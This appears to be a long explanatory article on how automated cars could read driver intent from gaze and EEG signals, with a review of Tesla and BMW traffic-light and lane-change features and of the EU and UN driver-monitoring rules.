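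All the drivers in the BMW experiment intervened in the critical failures, and nobody had a dangerous incident. That is encouraging, but the car made a mistake about every five or six minutes, and drivers trusted it less as the experiment went on. In the Volvo test-track experiments, the car drove reliably for half an hour before its only failure, and more than a quarter of the drivers crashed. The BMW result is therefore weak evidence that a driver would catch the first misread light after months of good performance.

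### Would the glance work as a command?

The opposite trends suggest that gaze gives some information about what the driver wants, but a car would need that information before it starts to move. Averaged over the eight seconds, 57.7% of drivers who meant to proceed were looking towards the path, compared with 55.3% of those who did not. If both shares changed at a steady rate, the gap would have been only about 2 percentage points at the moment of confirmation and about 15 points one second later. Even then, roughly half of the drivers who did not want to go would still have been looking towards the path.

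Illgner and colleagues also examined the two seconds around the confirmation. In that time, 29 of 30 drivers with attention-based confirmation and 16 of 21 with explicit confirmation looked towards the path for at least 200 milliseconds. Both results were significantly above 50%, which the researchers evidently treated as chance. But the zones are so wide that many drivers would probably pass this test in any two seconds of ordinary driving. It would be fairer to compare these results with those from two-second periods in which the driver wanted the car to wait.

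The evidence on drivers who did not want to proceed comes from a single roundabout, while the evidence on the other drivers comes from several kinds of junction. Unlike the other junctions, that roundabout also had a vehicle approaching. People look at an approaching vehicle whatever they intend to do, so the result may partly reflect the scene rather than the driver's wishes. Researchers could separate the two by showing the same approaching vehicle at different distances, so that some drivers choose to go and others to wait.

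Glances at a hazard are also easy to tell from glances along the path at a roundabout, because in right-hand traffic vehicles come from the left and the driver leaves to the right. At a traffic light, the signal and the path can be in almost the same direction. A signal head 3.5 m to one side is only 5 degrees from straight ahead at a distance of 40 m, well inside the 15-degree zone. A driver staring at a red light would therefore count as looking along the path, and a car that took this glance as confirmation might drive through the light.

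The experimenter's role adds some uncertainty about timing. In the attention-based groups, the car could go only after the driver had made the required glances. If drivers often made the glance towards the path last, this rule would have produced some of the apparent shift towards the path. The explicit groups showed a similar rise without such a rule, so the rule is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

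Nobody in the experiment used a car that set off in response to the driver's glance. Illgner and colleagues want to build one next, partly to find out whether it is safe. If drivers knew that looking down the road could make the car move, some might avoid looking where they need to, and others might look along the path before they had finished checking for traffic, to save time.

The closest test of a glance as a command is a virtual-reality experiment by Mok and colleagues, though there the glance made the car stop. In each of 17 pairs, one person was the occupant of an automated car and the other was a pedestrian. In Look to Yield, a single glance at the pedestrian made the car brake if it was between 25 and 14.4 m away. A coloured beam showed both people where the occupant was looking.

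With either Look to Yield or Look Away to Yield, pedestrians were better at judging when it was safe to cross than they were in a baseline condition, and both groups of participants accepted Look to Yield best. But the baseline had no beam, so the improvement may have come from the beam rather than from gaze control. The occupants were also told whether to stop the car, so the experiment did not test whether they would stop it by accident or overlook a pedestrian. The experiment used precise eye trackers built into the headsets, whereas the typical error of the camera in the BMW simulator is larger than the target around the pedestrian, which was only about 4 degrees wide at 25 m.

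### Braking without switching the automation off

If a car can misread a driver's permission, the driver needs an easy way to withdraw it. In most Level 2 cars, touching the brake switches the automation off, so a driver who slows down as a precaution has to switch it back on. This may discourage drivers from braking until they are sure something is wrong.

Illgner and colleagues counted how often drivers braked in potentially hazardous situations that did not require braking, such as when pedestrians stood beside a crossing. With attention-based confirmation, drivers braked in 24.6% of these situations when braking left the automation on and in 12.9% when braking switched it off. The researchers had not told drivers whether braking would switch off the automation, so drivers found out by braking.

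The researchers concluded that attention-based confirmation benefits especially from this kind of brake, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the brake matters at all. Across both kinds of confirmation, drivers braked in 25.3% of situations when the automation stayed on and 16.5% when it switched off. If the groups were about equal in size, the figures for explicit confirmation alone were about 26% and 20%, a smaller difference. However, the statistical test found no reliable evidence that the benefit depended on the kind of confirmation (p = 0.31).

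BMW already sells a version of this brake in its electric iX3. Drivers can brake lightly without switching off the assistance. According to BMWBlog, only a firm, deliberate push switches it off. BMW says on a product page that after light braking, the car accelerates back to its previous speed.

This is useful when the driver wants a little more space behind the vehicle ahead, but it could be dangerous if the software misreads a red light as green. The driver might brake lightly, expecting the car to finish the stop. When the driver releases the pedal, the software would still read the light as green, so the car could speed up towards it. Designers could prevent this by treating any braking near a junction as an objection and requiring the driver to press the accelerator before the car speeds up again.

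### What Tesla and BMW require

According to a leaked manual that Electrek (2020) quoted in March, Tesla's traffic-light feature at first slowed the car for every light it detected and required the driver's explicit confirmation to cross, even on green. By June, Tesla had relaxed the rule in the United States so that the car could continue on green without confirmation if it was behind another vehicle that was not stopping (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated*, 2020).

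Drivers using the feature with cruise control or Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring system, still have to confirm most green lights. According to the *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* page of Tesla's owner's manual, the car slows down and the screen shows a red line where the car will stop. If the driver briefly presses the accelerator, the line turns grey and the car continues. The driver does not have to press when following a vehicle through a green light, as long as the car is not in a turning lane and detects hands on the steering wheel.

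If the light changes from green to yellow after the driver presses to confirm, the car may still stop, and the driver then has to press again. This protects a driver who confirms too early, as long as the software reads the new colour correctly.

This design works well when the software misreads a red light as green, because the car still slows and waits. It works less well under the exception for following another vehicle, because that vehicle might cross just before the light changes or run the red light, and hands on the wheel do not show that the driver has looked at the signal. Confirmation also does not help when the camera misses a light altogether, because the car does not slow down if no red stop line appears on the screen.

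If a driver is slow to press to confirm, the car may stop at a green light, which Tesla warns may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision. Manual braking in a Tesla switches off Autosteer or cruise control, whereas light braking in the iX3 leaves its driver assistance on.

In 2023, BMW Group introduced a feature in the 5 Series that lets drivers confirm lane changes on motorways with a glance, and called it a world first. The car suggests a lane change, the driver looks in the wing mirror on that side, and the car steers into the next lane. When BMW Group extended the feature to other models, it said drivers no longer had to confirm with the turn signal.

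A driver in the BMW iX3 can keep both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must stay attentive and ready to intervene. When route guidance is active, the car also suggests lane changes before motorway junctions and exits, according to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* (2025).

A mirror glance is easier to use than a look along the road for three reasons. The mirror is well to one side, so the camera does not need to measure gaze very precisely. The car makes a suggestion first, so a glance counts only for a short time afterwards. The driver should also check the mirror before changing lane anyway. However, a driver who looks in the mirror, sees a fast motorcycle and decides to wait makes the same glance as one who sees an empty lane, so either the car's own sensors have to detect the motorcycle or the driver has to stop the manoeuvre.

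BMW Group's *BMW Highway Assistant* (2026) reports that customers have driven more than 200 million km hands-free. This shows that people use the system, but not how often a glance started an unwanted lane change.

BMW is introducing functions for town driving that depend on the driver's attention more generally. In Germany, the iX3 can already stop at red lights and set off again. *BMW Cars In The U.S. Will Soon Stop At Red Lights* (Dnistran, November 2026) reported that cars in the United States would gain this ability from December and would either set off automatically on green or prompt the driver to continue. A car that sets off automatically relies on its own reading of the light, so a driver who sees that it is still red has to brake.

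BMW Group writes in *Symbiotic Drive* that it also plans assistance with turns, roundabouts and giving way, provided the car detects an attentive driver. Matta reports in *BMW-Kreisverkehr-Assistent kommt erst 2027* that the German launch, originally planned for the end of 2026, has moved to 2027 and still needs official approval. Popa (2026), in *BMW will show navigation and driver assistance in one 3D view*, links the timing to a change in the UN rules on manoeuvres that the car starts itself.

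### Pointing out something the car has underrated

Confirmation gives the driver a say in whether the car goes, but drivers may also know why it should be careful. For example, someone in a van parked at the kerb might be about to open the door. If the driver could point this out, the car could choose a suitable response without handing back control.

Researchers at Honda first tried this in a simulator, with an experimenter secretly standing in for the software. Drivers looked at a vehicle that worried them and said "Watch out", and the experimenter made the car slow down or change lanes. The drivers found this useful but wanted to see what the car was planning and what it expected other vehicles to do.

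In *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021) then built a working version for motorways. The car's software estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to move into the car's own lane. If the driver looks at a vehicle and presses a button, the software raises that vehicle's probability to 100% until it has changed lane or is no longer relevant. The planning software then decides how to respond, for example by slowing down or changing lane.

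The software has to work out which vehicle the driver means, even when the gaze line misses all of them. It selects the one at the smallest angle from that line, using

sin α = (distance from the vehicle to the gaze line) / (distance from the driver's car to the vehicle).

Suppose the gaze line passes 1.5 m from a car 20 m away and 2 m from a truck 60 m away. The software selects the truck because its angle from the gaze line is smaller, at 1.9 degrees compared with 4.3 degrees for the car, even though the line passes closer to the car in metres. The truck turns red on a display so the driver can check the choice.

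In one test drive, the driver pointed out a sports car stuck behind a slow truck, and the automated car changed lane before the sports car pulled out. In another, the driver pointed out a van about to join from a slip road, and the automated car slowed smoothly. Without the hint, it braked hard when the van moved across. These were demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues had not yet tested the system with a group of users. Sometimes the software had already predicted the movement of the vehicle the driver pointed out, so part of the benefit will depend on how often drivers anticipate something the software has not.

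The button lets the driver look at anything without the car treating the glance as an instruction. BMW uses steering as a hint in a similar way. Auto Express' *BMW’s new ADAS tech* describes an iX3 prototype that could cross the centre line to pass a cyclist if the driver first steered slightly to indicate the move.

Software can also use a driver's gaze when the driver isn't deliberately signaling. In *Human-Vehicle Cooperative Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving Under Complex Traffic Environments*, Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2022) combined drivers' gaze points with images from the car's camera. They used a filter that predicts where an object will move next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The method improved detection of hazardous objects and predicted their paths better than simple object detection did.

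At a junction, the car's software could similarly analyse the part of the image where the driver is looking more closely, which might reveal a traffic light it had missed. The driver's gaze can't correct a misread colour, though, because drivers look at the same place whether the light is red or green.

### What to do when the car and the driver disagree

How the car should respond depends on how strong the driver's signal is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that one in 5,000 of the lights that the software classifies as green is really red. If a signal from gaze or brain activity is eight times as likely at a misread light as at a correctly read one, detecting it raises the probability that the light is red to about one in 625. That would justify easing off the accelerator, which would do little harm and leave more time to react, but not braking hard with another vehicle close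 behind.

A hard press of the brake is much stronger evidence. If drivers brake hard at 80% of misread lights and at one in 10,000 correctly read lights, a hard press raises the probability of a misreading to about 60%. The car should then keep slowing even if the driver releases the pedal.

The decision table applies the same reasoning to a Level 2 car approaching a traffic light. "Red" in the second column means the driver brakes or gives another sign of wanting to stop, and "green" means they press the accelerator to confirm. A driver who looks at the light but does neither belongs under "nothing clear", because they may be waiting to see what the car does.

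| The car detects | The driver seems to have seen | Safest response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Stop at the line. |
| Red | Green | Stop, and show the driver that the car has detected a red light. Set off only if the driver confirms again after checking. |
| Red | Nothing clear | Stop, and warn the driver if they are not watching the road. |
| Green | Red | Ease off at once if the sign is weak, and brake if the driver brakes. Do not speed up again without explicit confirmation. |
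| Green | Green | Proceed, but stop if the light changes and there is room to do so. |
| Green | Nothing clear | Prompt the driver early and slow gently. Without an answer, stop at the line if traffic behind allows it. |

The last row is the hardest to accept in everyday driving, because the car is usually right about a green light and other drivers do not expect it to stop. The prompt also has to come early, about 76 m before the line for a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and gives the driver two seconds to answer. The car covers 28 m in those two seconds and needs another 48 m to stop at a gentle 2 m/s². At that distance, the light may still change before the car arrives.

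## Using brain responses to correct or train the driving software

When a car's reading of a traffic light differs from its driver's, the driver's brain activity may show this before the driver presses anything. Researchers have tried to use such responses in two ways. In live correction, the occupant wears a sensor, and the car uses the signal to change its decision during the trip. In offline training, researchers record brain activity from a group of people once and train a neural network to predict it from pictures of the road. The network's predictions then help train the driving software, so nobody on the road needs a sensor.

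Using brain responses to correct or train driving software is not close to practical. In a real car, software could correctly detect whether a driver agreed with the car's suggestion only about seven times in ten. Offline training with brain responses has produced better driving in a simulator, but a simple measure of risk might have worked just as well.

### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a change in EEG voltage after a person perceives a mistake. In the early 1990s, researchers described it as a brief dip in voltage over the front and centre of the head, just after people made an error in a task that demanded quick choices. People also produce one when they see a machine do something wrong. The response is involuntary, so a car could collect this feedback without prompting the driver.

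The brain response also depends on the size of the mistake. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, 16 people steered a cursor to a target while the software occasionally rotated the cursor's movement by varying amounts. The classifier's output varied with the size of the rotation, though not in proportion to it. A driver's brain might therefore respond clearly when the car turns onto the wrong road and hardly at all when it starts to slow a little late.

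An error-related potential shows that something differed from what the person expected or wanted. If the driver misreads a traffic light that the car has read correctly, the driver's brain may respond as if the car were wrong.

### Correcting the car during the trip

Live correction works as a loop:

1. The car shows what it is about to do, or starts to do it.
2. The software extracts the EEG from the next fraction of a second.
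3. A classifier decides whether this EEG contains an error-related potential.
4. If it does not, the car keeps its decision. If it does, the car reverses the decision or asks the driver to confirm it.

Showing the decision first gives the software an exact moment from which to time the brain response, and leaves time to correct a mistake. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h misreads a red light as green and displays a green symbol 80 m before the line. If the classifier needs 0.7 seconds of EEG, the car still has about 70 m left and can stop with gentle braking of 1.4 m/s².

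Zhang, Chavarriaga and Khaliliardali (2015), in *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task*, tested one part of this loop, reading drivers' brain responses. Twenty-two people drove in a simulator, and eight drove a real car on a closed road with its assistance features switched off.

Road signs told the drivers which way to turn at the next junction. As they approached it, grey arrows appeared for all the possible directions. A second later, one arrow turned green to show the car's supposed prediction of their turn. The green arrow was incorrect in 30% of cases. Chavarriaga and colleagues explain that the grey arrows were there to separate the brain's response to seeing arrows from its response to what the green one meant. The grey arrows produced the same response whether the green arrow was correct or incorrect. The responses to correct and incorrect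 green arrows differed 200 to 600 milliseconds after the arrow turned green.

The classifier's average accuracy was 69.8% in the simulator and 68.2% in the real car, and it did about as well when it ran live. Because 30% of the arrows were wrong, a classifier that always answered "the driver agrees" would be right 70% of the time, so these figures are informative only if right and wrong arrows were weighted equally. Zhang and colleagues report that all their results were significantly better than chance, which is consistent with equal weighting.

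### Why 70% accuracy is too low to reverse a decision

Suppose the classifier detects 70% of the driver's disagreements and wrongly reports disagreement in 30% of the other cases. Suppose also that the driver is always right, and that the car has two options and switches to the other whenever the classifier reports disagreement.

| Decisions the car gets wrong by itself | Chance that a decision is wrong if the classifier reports disagreement | Decisions wrong after switching |
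|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 21% | 30% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in about 2,100 | 30% |

The last column never changes because the car is in effect using the classifier's output instead of its own. Switching helps only if the car is wrong more often than the classifier. For a car that misreads one light in 5,000, switching would cause far more errors than it corrected. Such a car could at most use the signal to slow down or to ask the driver.

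Weak signals are more useful when the car can collect many of them. Under the same assumptions, each detected disagreement multiplies the odds that the car is wrong by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Ten detections in a row would raise the probability that it is wrong from one in 5,000 to roughly one half, if they were independent. A car could gather ten responses to its following distance in a few minutes and adjust the distance at little risk, but it would have to correct a misread red light before it could gather that many.

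Chavarriaga and colleagues point to experiments in which machines learned from error-related potentials even though the classifier missed many of them. The machines used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher numerical reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses these signals to help train a seven-joint robot arm to reach past obstacles. With the best weighting of the brain signal, the arm learned consistently faster than with a reward based only on the task, but the benefit depended on the weighting.

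Most earlier systems treated the brain signal as a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises this for discarding what the classifier could indicate about how likely an error is. Many systems also need to be calibrated for each user.

### A sensor in the ear

Drivers will not put on a 64-electrode cap like the one Zhang's participants wore. Shin, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *Wearable EEG electronics for a Brain–AI Closed-Loop System*, built a wireless device that resembles an earbud, with electrodes like temporary tattoos. A deep learning classifier checks the device's recordings for error-related potentials. If it detects one, the machine corrects its decision; otherwise, the machine reinforces it. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the loop with autonomous vehicles, maze solvers and assistant interfaces.

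Movement is a serious problem for EEG in a car. *Wearable Electronics for Precision Diagnosis Through Advanced Manufacturing and Integration* reports that the device picked up 8.5 times less noise than commercial alternatives while the wearer walked, but walking does not reproduce the vibration of a car or a driver's glances over the shoulder.

Treating the absence of an error-related potential as a sign of success is a bigger worry. A passenger reading a book produces no such potential when the car runs a red light, so the car would become more likely to repeat the mistake. A production car also makes few mistakes for such a loop to correct, unlike a maze solver, and the classifier's own errors would soon outnumber them.

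### Learning to predict the brain's response

Offline training removes the need for the earbud. A group at the University of Technology Sydney first tried it by training software to copy an expert driver while also predicting human behaviour. In *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems Through Synchronized Human Behavior Data*, Duan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that data on where people looked raised the software's score from 50.63 to 51.29 in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Brain data brought no significant improvement. They blamed the limited accuracy of software in recognising when a driver intended to brake, and differences in how fast and how well the drivers reacted.

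The group's next attempt worked better. For *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 people to drive in CARLA with a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. They analysed data from 20 participants and excluded the other 12, who had motion sickness or were not engaged enough in the driving.

The drivers followed a vehicle travelling at up to 29 km/h, which braked without warning at intervals of 4 to 7 seconds. To keep the drivers from hanging back, the researchers told them that another vehicle was close behind. They discarded braking events when the driver was not looking at the vehicle ahead.

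When the vehicle braked, the drivers produced a P300, the rise in voltage that follows a surprising or important event. Zhuang and colleagues labelled each response as strong or weak, using a threshold of 1.7 microvolts that divided the data in half. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from a short sequence of segmentation images, in which each pixel shows only what type of object it belongs to, such as road or vehicle. The network was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

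### The reward, term by term

The driving software learned to accelerate and brake by reinforcement learning. At each step, it received the reward

r = β·r_cog + r_collide + ω·r_idle + δ·r_gap

| Term | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| β·r_cog | At every step | Subtracts the predicted probability of a strong brain response, because β is −1 |
| r_collide | In a collision | Subtracts 100 |
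| ω·r_idle | Below 0.2 m/s | Subtracts 1, multiplied by the weight ω |
| δ·r_gap | At every step | Rewards a suitable time gap to the vehicle ahead, multiplied by the weight δ |

The software therefore loses 0.9 points for each step in which the network predicts a strong response with 90% probability. About 111 such steps add up to the penalty for one collision. The brain term is useful because it comes early and can penalise the dangerous approach itself. A collision penalty comes only after the crash, and the software then has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it.

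### How well the trained software drove

Zhuang and colleagues compared their method with five others at following a vehicle that brakes suddenly and at turning left across traffic that does not give way. They trained the software five times with each method and tested it in a simulated town not used in training. The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the software completed with a penalty for collisions.

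The number of collisions is not reported, but it can be estimated from the infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.6 after one collision. If drives stopped as soon as a collision occurred, an average score of 0.84 would mean that 40% of drives had a collision.

| Training method | Driving score, braking | Estimated drives with a collision | Driving score, left turn | Estimated drives with a collision |
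|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 85% | 45 ± 19 | 80% |
| The same, with collisions as a separate cost to limit | 35 ± 34 | 70% | 32 ± 22 | 80% |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 70% | 29 ± 3 | 95% |
| Human guidance during training | 44 ± 29 | 83% | 31 ± 30 | 80% |
| Reward learned from human preferences | 66 ± 39 | 50% | 49 ± 28 | 73% |
| Reward with predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 40% | 57 ± 10 | 58% |

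The brain-based reward performed best in both tasks, although software that crashes in 40% of drives still drives very poorly. In the braking task, its lead over standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 13-point lead over the reward learned from human preferences could be. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five training runs, that 13-point lead has a standard error of about 22 points, and in the left-turn task even the 12-point lead over standard reinforcement learning is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 10 points.

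The paper's spread figures need some caution. It reports route completion in the braking task as 85 ± 43%, but percentages that average 85 and cannot exceed 100 can't vary that much, so this is probably a misprint.

The reward learned from human preferences is the most interesting comparison because it also uses human judgment. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips and chose the better driving in each, which took about 10 hours. Recording EEG from 32 people is not much less work, so the brain-based method would have to produce better driving to be worth using, and five runs are too few to show that it does.

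### Surprise is not the same as danger

A P300 can be strong because an event was unexpected, because it mattered to the task or because the task was hard. Zhuang and colleagues note that a surprising event can produce a similar response even when it is irrelevant to the task. In their experiment, the vehicle ahead braked every few seconds, so drivers must soon have expected it, and surprise may have contributed fairly little to their responses.

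One of their results suggests that the strength of the brain response depends heavily on whether the driver has to act. In sessions where software handled the accelerator and brake and participants only steered, their brain responses to the vehicle ahead braking were significantly weaker. They may have felt in less danger, or they may have had less to do. Either way, this is discouraging for live correction, because a supervising driver is in much the same position and may give a weaker signal than the drivers whose recordings trained the classifier.

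The brain term also doesn't measure whether the car made a good decision, because the people in the experiment were responding to another vehicle, not to a mistake by the driving software. The penalty depends only on the scene, so braking and accelerating in the same scene receive the same penalty at that moment. The software can reduce the penalty only by changing which scenes it gets into and how long it stays in them.

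Learning to avoid alarming scenes is sensible when the car is following another vehicle, because the easiest way to do so is to keep a longer gap. In other situations it could lead to bad driving. A car might avoid a street with a harmless carnival procession. It might also pass a wobbling cyclist quickly to shorten the scene and reduce the penalty, unless the risk of a collision outweighed that reduction. Dangers that look ordinary would carry no penalty.

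Running a red light at a quiet junction is one of those dangers. The braking task had no traffic lights for people to respond to, so the network could not learn about them from those responses. Segmentation images also normally give a traffic light the same label whatever its colour, so software given only these images could not tell red from green, however good the brain data were.

To teach the car about red lights, researchers would have to record people's brain responses as they watch the software drive, including when it runs a red light. They would then have to predict the viewers' error-related potentials from both the scene and the software's action. The predictor would also need colour images. Zhuang and colleagues say their current predictor is specific to its scenario and hope larger data sets will make it more general.

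### Would a simpler measure do as well?

An obvious alternative to the brain term is time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the difference in speed. If the car travels at 8 m/s and is 10 m behind a vehicle moving at 3 m/s, they will collide in 2 seconds unless one changes speed. The reward could subtract 1 − T/5, where T is the time to collision in seconds, limited to between 0 and 5. In this example, the penalty would be 0.6 and would rise as the gap closed.

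The simulator already provides everything needed to calculate time to collision. Zhuang and colleagues trained their driving network to estimate it as a side task, with the same limit of 5 seconds. But none of their comparisons replaces the brain term with a time-to-collision penalty, so the network may have learned to recognise a vehicle that is close and getting closer, and any early penalty for this might have helped as much.

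The network predicts from images, so it can use only what is visible in them, and the brain data can contribute only by showing which visible features matter. Engineers already know which features matter for a braking vehicle. Brain responses could be more valuable where time to collision is a poor measure of danger, such as when a ball rolls out from between parked cars and a driver expects a child to follow.

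Two more sets of training runs would help show whether the EEG was responsible for the improvement. One would replace the brain term with the time-to-collision penalty. The other would keep the network but train it on brain responses shuffled at random between scenes. If the driving were just as good with either, the improvement would not have come from the EEG.

### What became of Nissan's Brain-to-Vehicle

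Nissan came closer than any other carmaker to promising live correction as a product. Press coverage listed on CNBI Lab's *CNBI-NISSAN* page suggests that it had been working with EPFL since at least 2011. It announced Brain-to-Vehicle in January 2018. World Economic Forum's *This car will use your brain-waves to help you drive* (2018) described a skullcap that would send readings to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

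Nissan's *Brain-to-Vehicle* page describes two functions for the system. In manual driving, it would detect that the driver was preparing to move and begin steering or slowing 0.2 to 0.5 seconds sooner than the average driver would. In automated driving, it would use error-related potentials to detect when the driver was uncomfortable, for example because the car was going too fast, and adjust its driving style. Errors in a weak signal matter less for driving style than for traffic lights, because the car can learn from many responses and a wrong adjustment does little harm.

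Bitbrain, which developed the headset with Nissan, claims in *Nissan’s Brain-to-Vehicle Technology Connects Our Brains With Vehicles* that the technology could shorten braking distance by nearly 27 metres at 100 km/h, about as far as the car travels in one second. Nissan's own figures correspond to a smaller saving of 6 to 14 metres. Bitbrain adds that each user first had to complete a calibration drive, as visitors did in a simulator at the 2018 Consumer Electronics Show.

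Brain-to-Vehicle does not appear to have reached a production car, and Nissan's page on the project is now in its website archive. The company's brain research turned to training racing drivers, and none of this later work corrects or trains driving software. At the end of the 2020/21 Formula E season, Nissan launched Brain to Performance, which uses electrical brain stimulation to try to improve drivers' reactions and learning. Nissan has also explored offering related training to customers at dealerships. *How the brain revs up to make racing drivers go faster* (University of Essex, 2025) describes a study of how racing practice changes the brain. The research team included Lucian Gheorghe, who led Brain to Performance and worked on the earlier EEG experiments.

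No other carmaker appears to have announced such a product either. According to Bitbrain, Hyundai Mobis unveiled a cabin monitor in 2022 that combines EEG with heart rate and posture to detect drowsiness and stress, and can respond by engaging automated driving. Mercedes-Benz showed a concept car whose occupants could select functions by concentrating on parts of the dashboard.

The most recent proposal is from the Chinese carmaker Chery. In November 2026, the Russian magazine За рулем reported in *Управление функциями машины «силой мысли»* that Chery had applied to the European Patent Office for a patent on a headband with dry electrodes. The headband would let the driver operate the windows, locks, climate control, seats and exterior lights, according to Autonews' *Chery предложила управлять функциями автомобиля «силой мысли»*.

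## Keeping the driver's attention on the road

Cars on sale monitor drivers with cameras and steering-wheel sensors instead of brain signals, and respond to inattention with anything from showing a dashboard symbol to stopping the car. These measures are fairly good at getting drivers to look up or touch the wheel, but there is much less evidence that they get drivers to understand the scene ahead. The warnings that European rules require can also come too late for a driver who looks down just before a red light.

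### From a dashboard symbol to a locked feature

The mildest measure is a clear display of which features are on and what the car is about to do. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems and requires that drivers be able to tell the Level 2 status display from that of any more automated system in the same car. However, a display helps only drivers who look at it, which takes their eyes off the road.

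Each reminder is for a specific action, such as holding the wheel or looking at the road. The first reminder to hold the wheel can be purely visual. A reminder to look at the road must include sound or vibration unless the car can be sure the driver has seen the message, because someone looking at their lap will miss a symbol on the dashboard. If the driver does not respond, the car makes the reminder more intense and then tells them to take over the steering immediately.

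Slowing the car can get the attention of a driver who has learned to ignore chimes, because the driver feels it. It also gives the driver more time. The last 40 m before a stop line take 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.8 seconds at 30 km/h. But drivers behind do not know why the car is slowing.

A full stop protects people when the driver is asleep or ill, but a car stopped in a highway lane is a hazard. UNECE therefore requires cars that can propose or start lane changes to be able to move to a slower lane or an emergency lane during such a stop on a highway, where this is possible and safe.

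The last measure is to lock the driver out of the feature. Regulation 171 requires a lockout for the rest of the drive at least when the driver's inattention has made the car begin more than one such stop. A lockout gives drivers a reason to heed warnings, but a driver who is too tired to supervise then has to drive by hand, which may be no safer.

### One driver looking at a phone

Suppose a driver in a Level 2 car at 50 km/h looks down at a phone in their lap and keeps looking at it, with one hand on the wheel. The original text of Regulation 171 gives the latest time for each response:

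| Time since the driver looked down | Distance covered | What the car must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 69 m | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | 111 m | Made the request more intense, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | 181 m | Told the driver to take over the steering at once |
| 18 s | 250 m | Begun to bring itself to a stop |

If the car then braked at a gentle 2 m/s², it would stop about 25 seconds and 300 m after the driver looked down. Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages.

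These times are too long to help with the misread traffic light. If the driver looks down 80 m before the stop line, the first required warning comes with 11 m left, and the car crosses the line 0.8 seconds later. In the Japanese experiment on driver briefings, the median response to an alert took between two and three seconds. Warnings therefore help mainly by making long looks away less common over a whole journey, so the driver is more likely to be watching already when the car makes a mistake.

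A driver can also satisfy a timer without paying much attention. Under Regulation 171, a look back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count. Someone who alternated between looking at a phone for 4.9 seconds and at the road for 0.3 seconds would never reach the five-second limit, although their eyes would be off the road 94% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look back, but leaves the details to them.

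### A distraction warning for every new car

EU Regulation 2023/2590 applies to distraction in any car, with or without Level 2 features. In July, Shu (2026) reported in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that all new cars sold in Europe must now have a system that warns distracted drivers.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out technical requirements for a system that warns drivers when they look down for too long. The system switches on above 20 km/h and measures how long the driver looks into a zone that starts 30 degrees below eye level. It must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. The warning must include a visual signal and either sound or vibration.

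The lower-speed limit is generous for town driving. At 45 km/h, a driver could look at their lap for 75 m before the car had to warn them. Background research published by the European Commission found that glances away from the road of more than two seconds significantly increase the risk of a crash, and cites recommended limits of 1.6 and 2 seconds. A driver who keeps glancing at a phone for about a second at a time, like the one who emptied the AttenD buffer, would not trigger the required warning.

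By default, the zone leaves out the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. It therefore covers a phone in the lap but may not cover one held just below the windscreen.

Approval authorities check the system with at least one test driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Passing this check is weak evidence of how well the system works for drivers with beards or sunglasses.

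A distraction-warning rule that covers all cars has a more limited aim than a rule for supervising automation. A person steering by hand who looks down for too long soon drifts in the lane, and the warning adds to that feedback. With Level 2 assistance on, the car holds its lane however long the driver looks away, so the rules have to ensure that the driver resumes supervising or the car stops.

| | EU distraction warning | UN Regulation 171 |
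|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Above 20 km/h, including manual driving | While Level 2 assistance is on |
| What the car monitors | Long looks downward | Hands on the wheel, and looks away from anything relevant to driving |
| Latest first warning for the eyes | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, 6 s at lower speeds | 5 s above 10 km/h |
| If the driver ignores it | The warning may continue and intensify | The car escalates its warnings and then stops |
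| Can the driver switch it off? | Yes, until the next start | Only by not using the assistance |

Manufacturers may suspend the distraction warning while a Level 2 system with suitable monitoring of its own is active. At 50 km/h, the first warning could then come after 5 seconds instead of 3.5, even though drivers find it easiest to stop watching the road in this mode.

Countries outside the EU can also adopt the distraction rule. According to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 183 in March 2026, based on the EU text.

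### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

Regulation 171 sorts manoeuvres by who decides on them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the manoeuvre and waits for the driver to agree. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice and goes ahead unless the driver intervenes. The notice should be at least three seconds where possible, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 m. The car may not start any of these manoeuvres while it is warning the driver about inattention.

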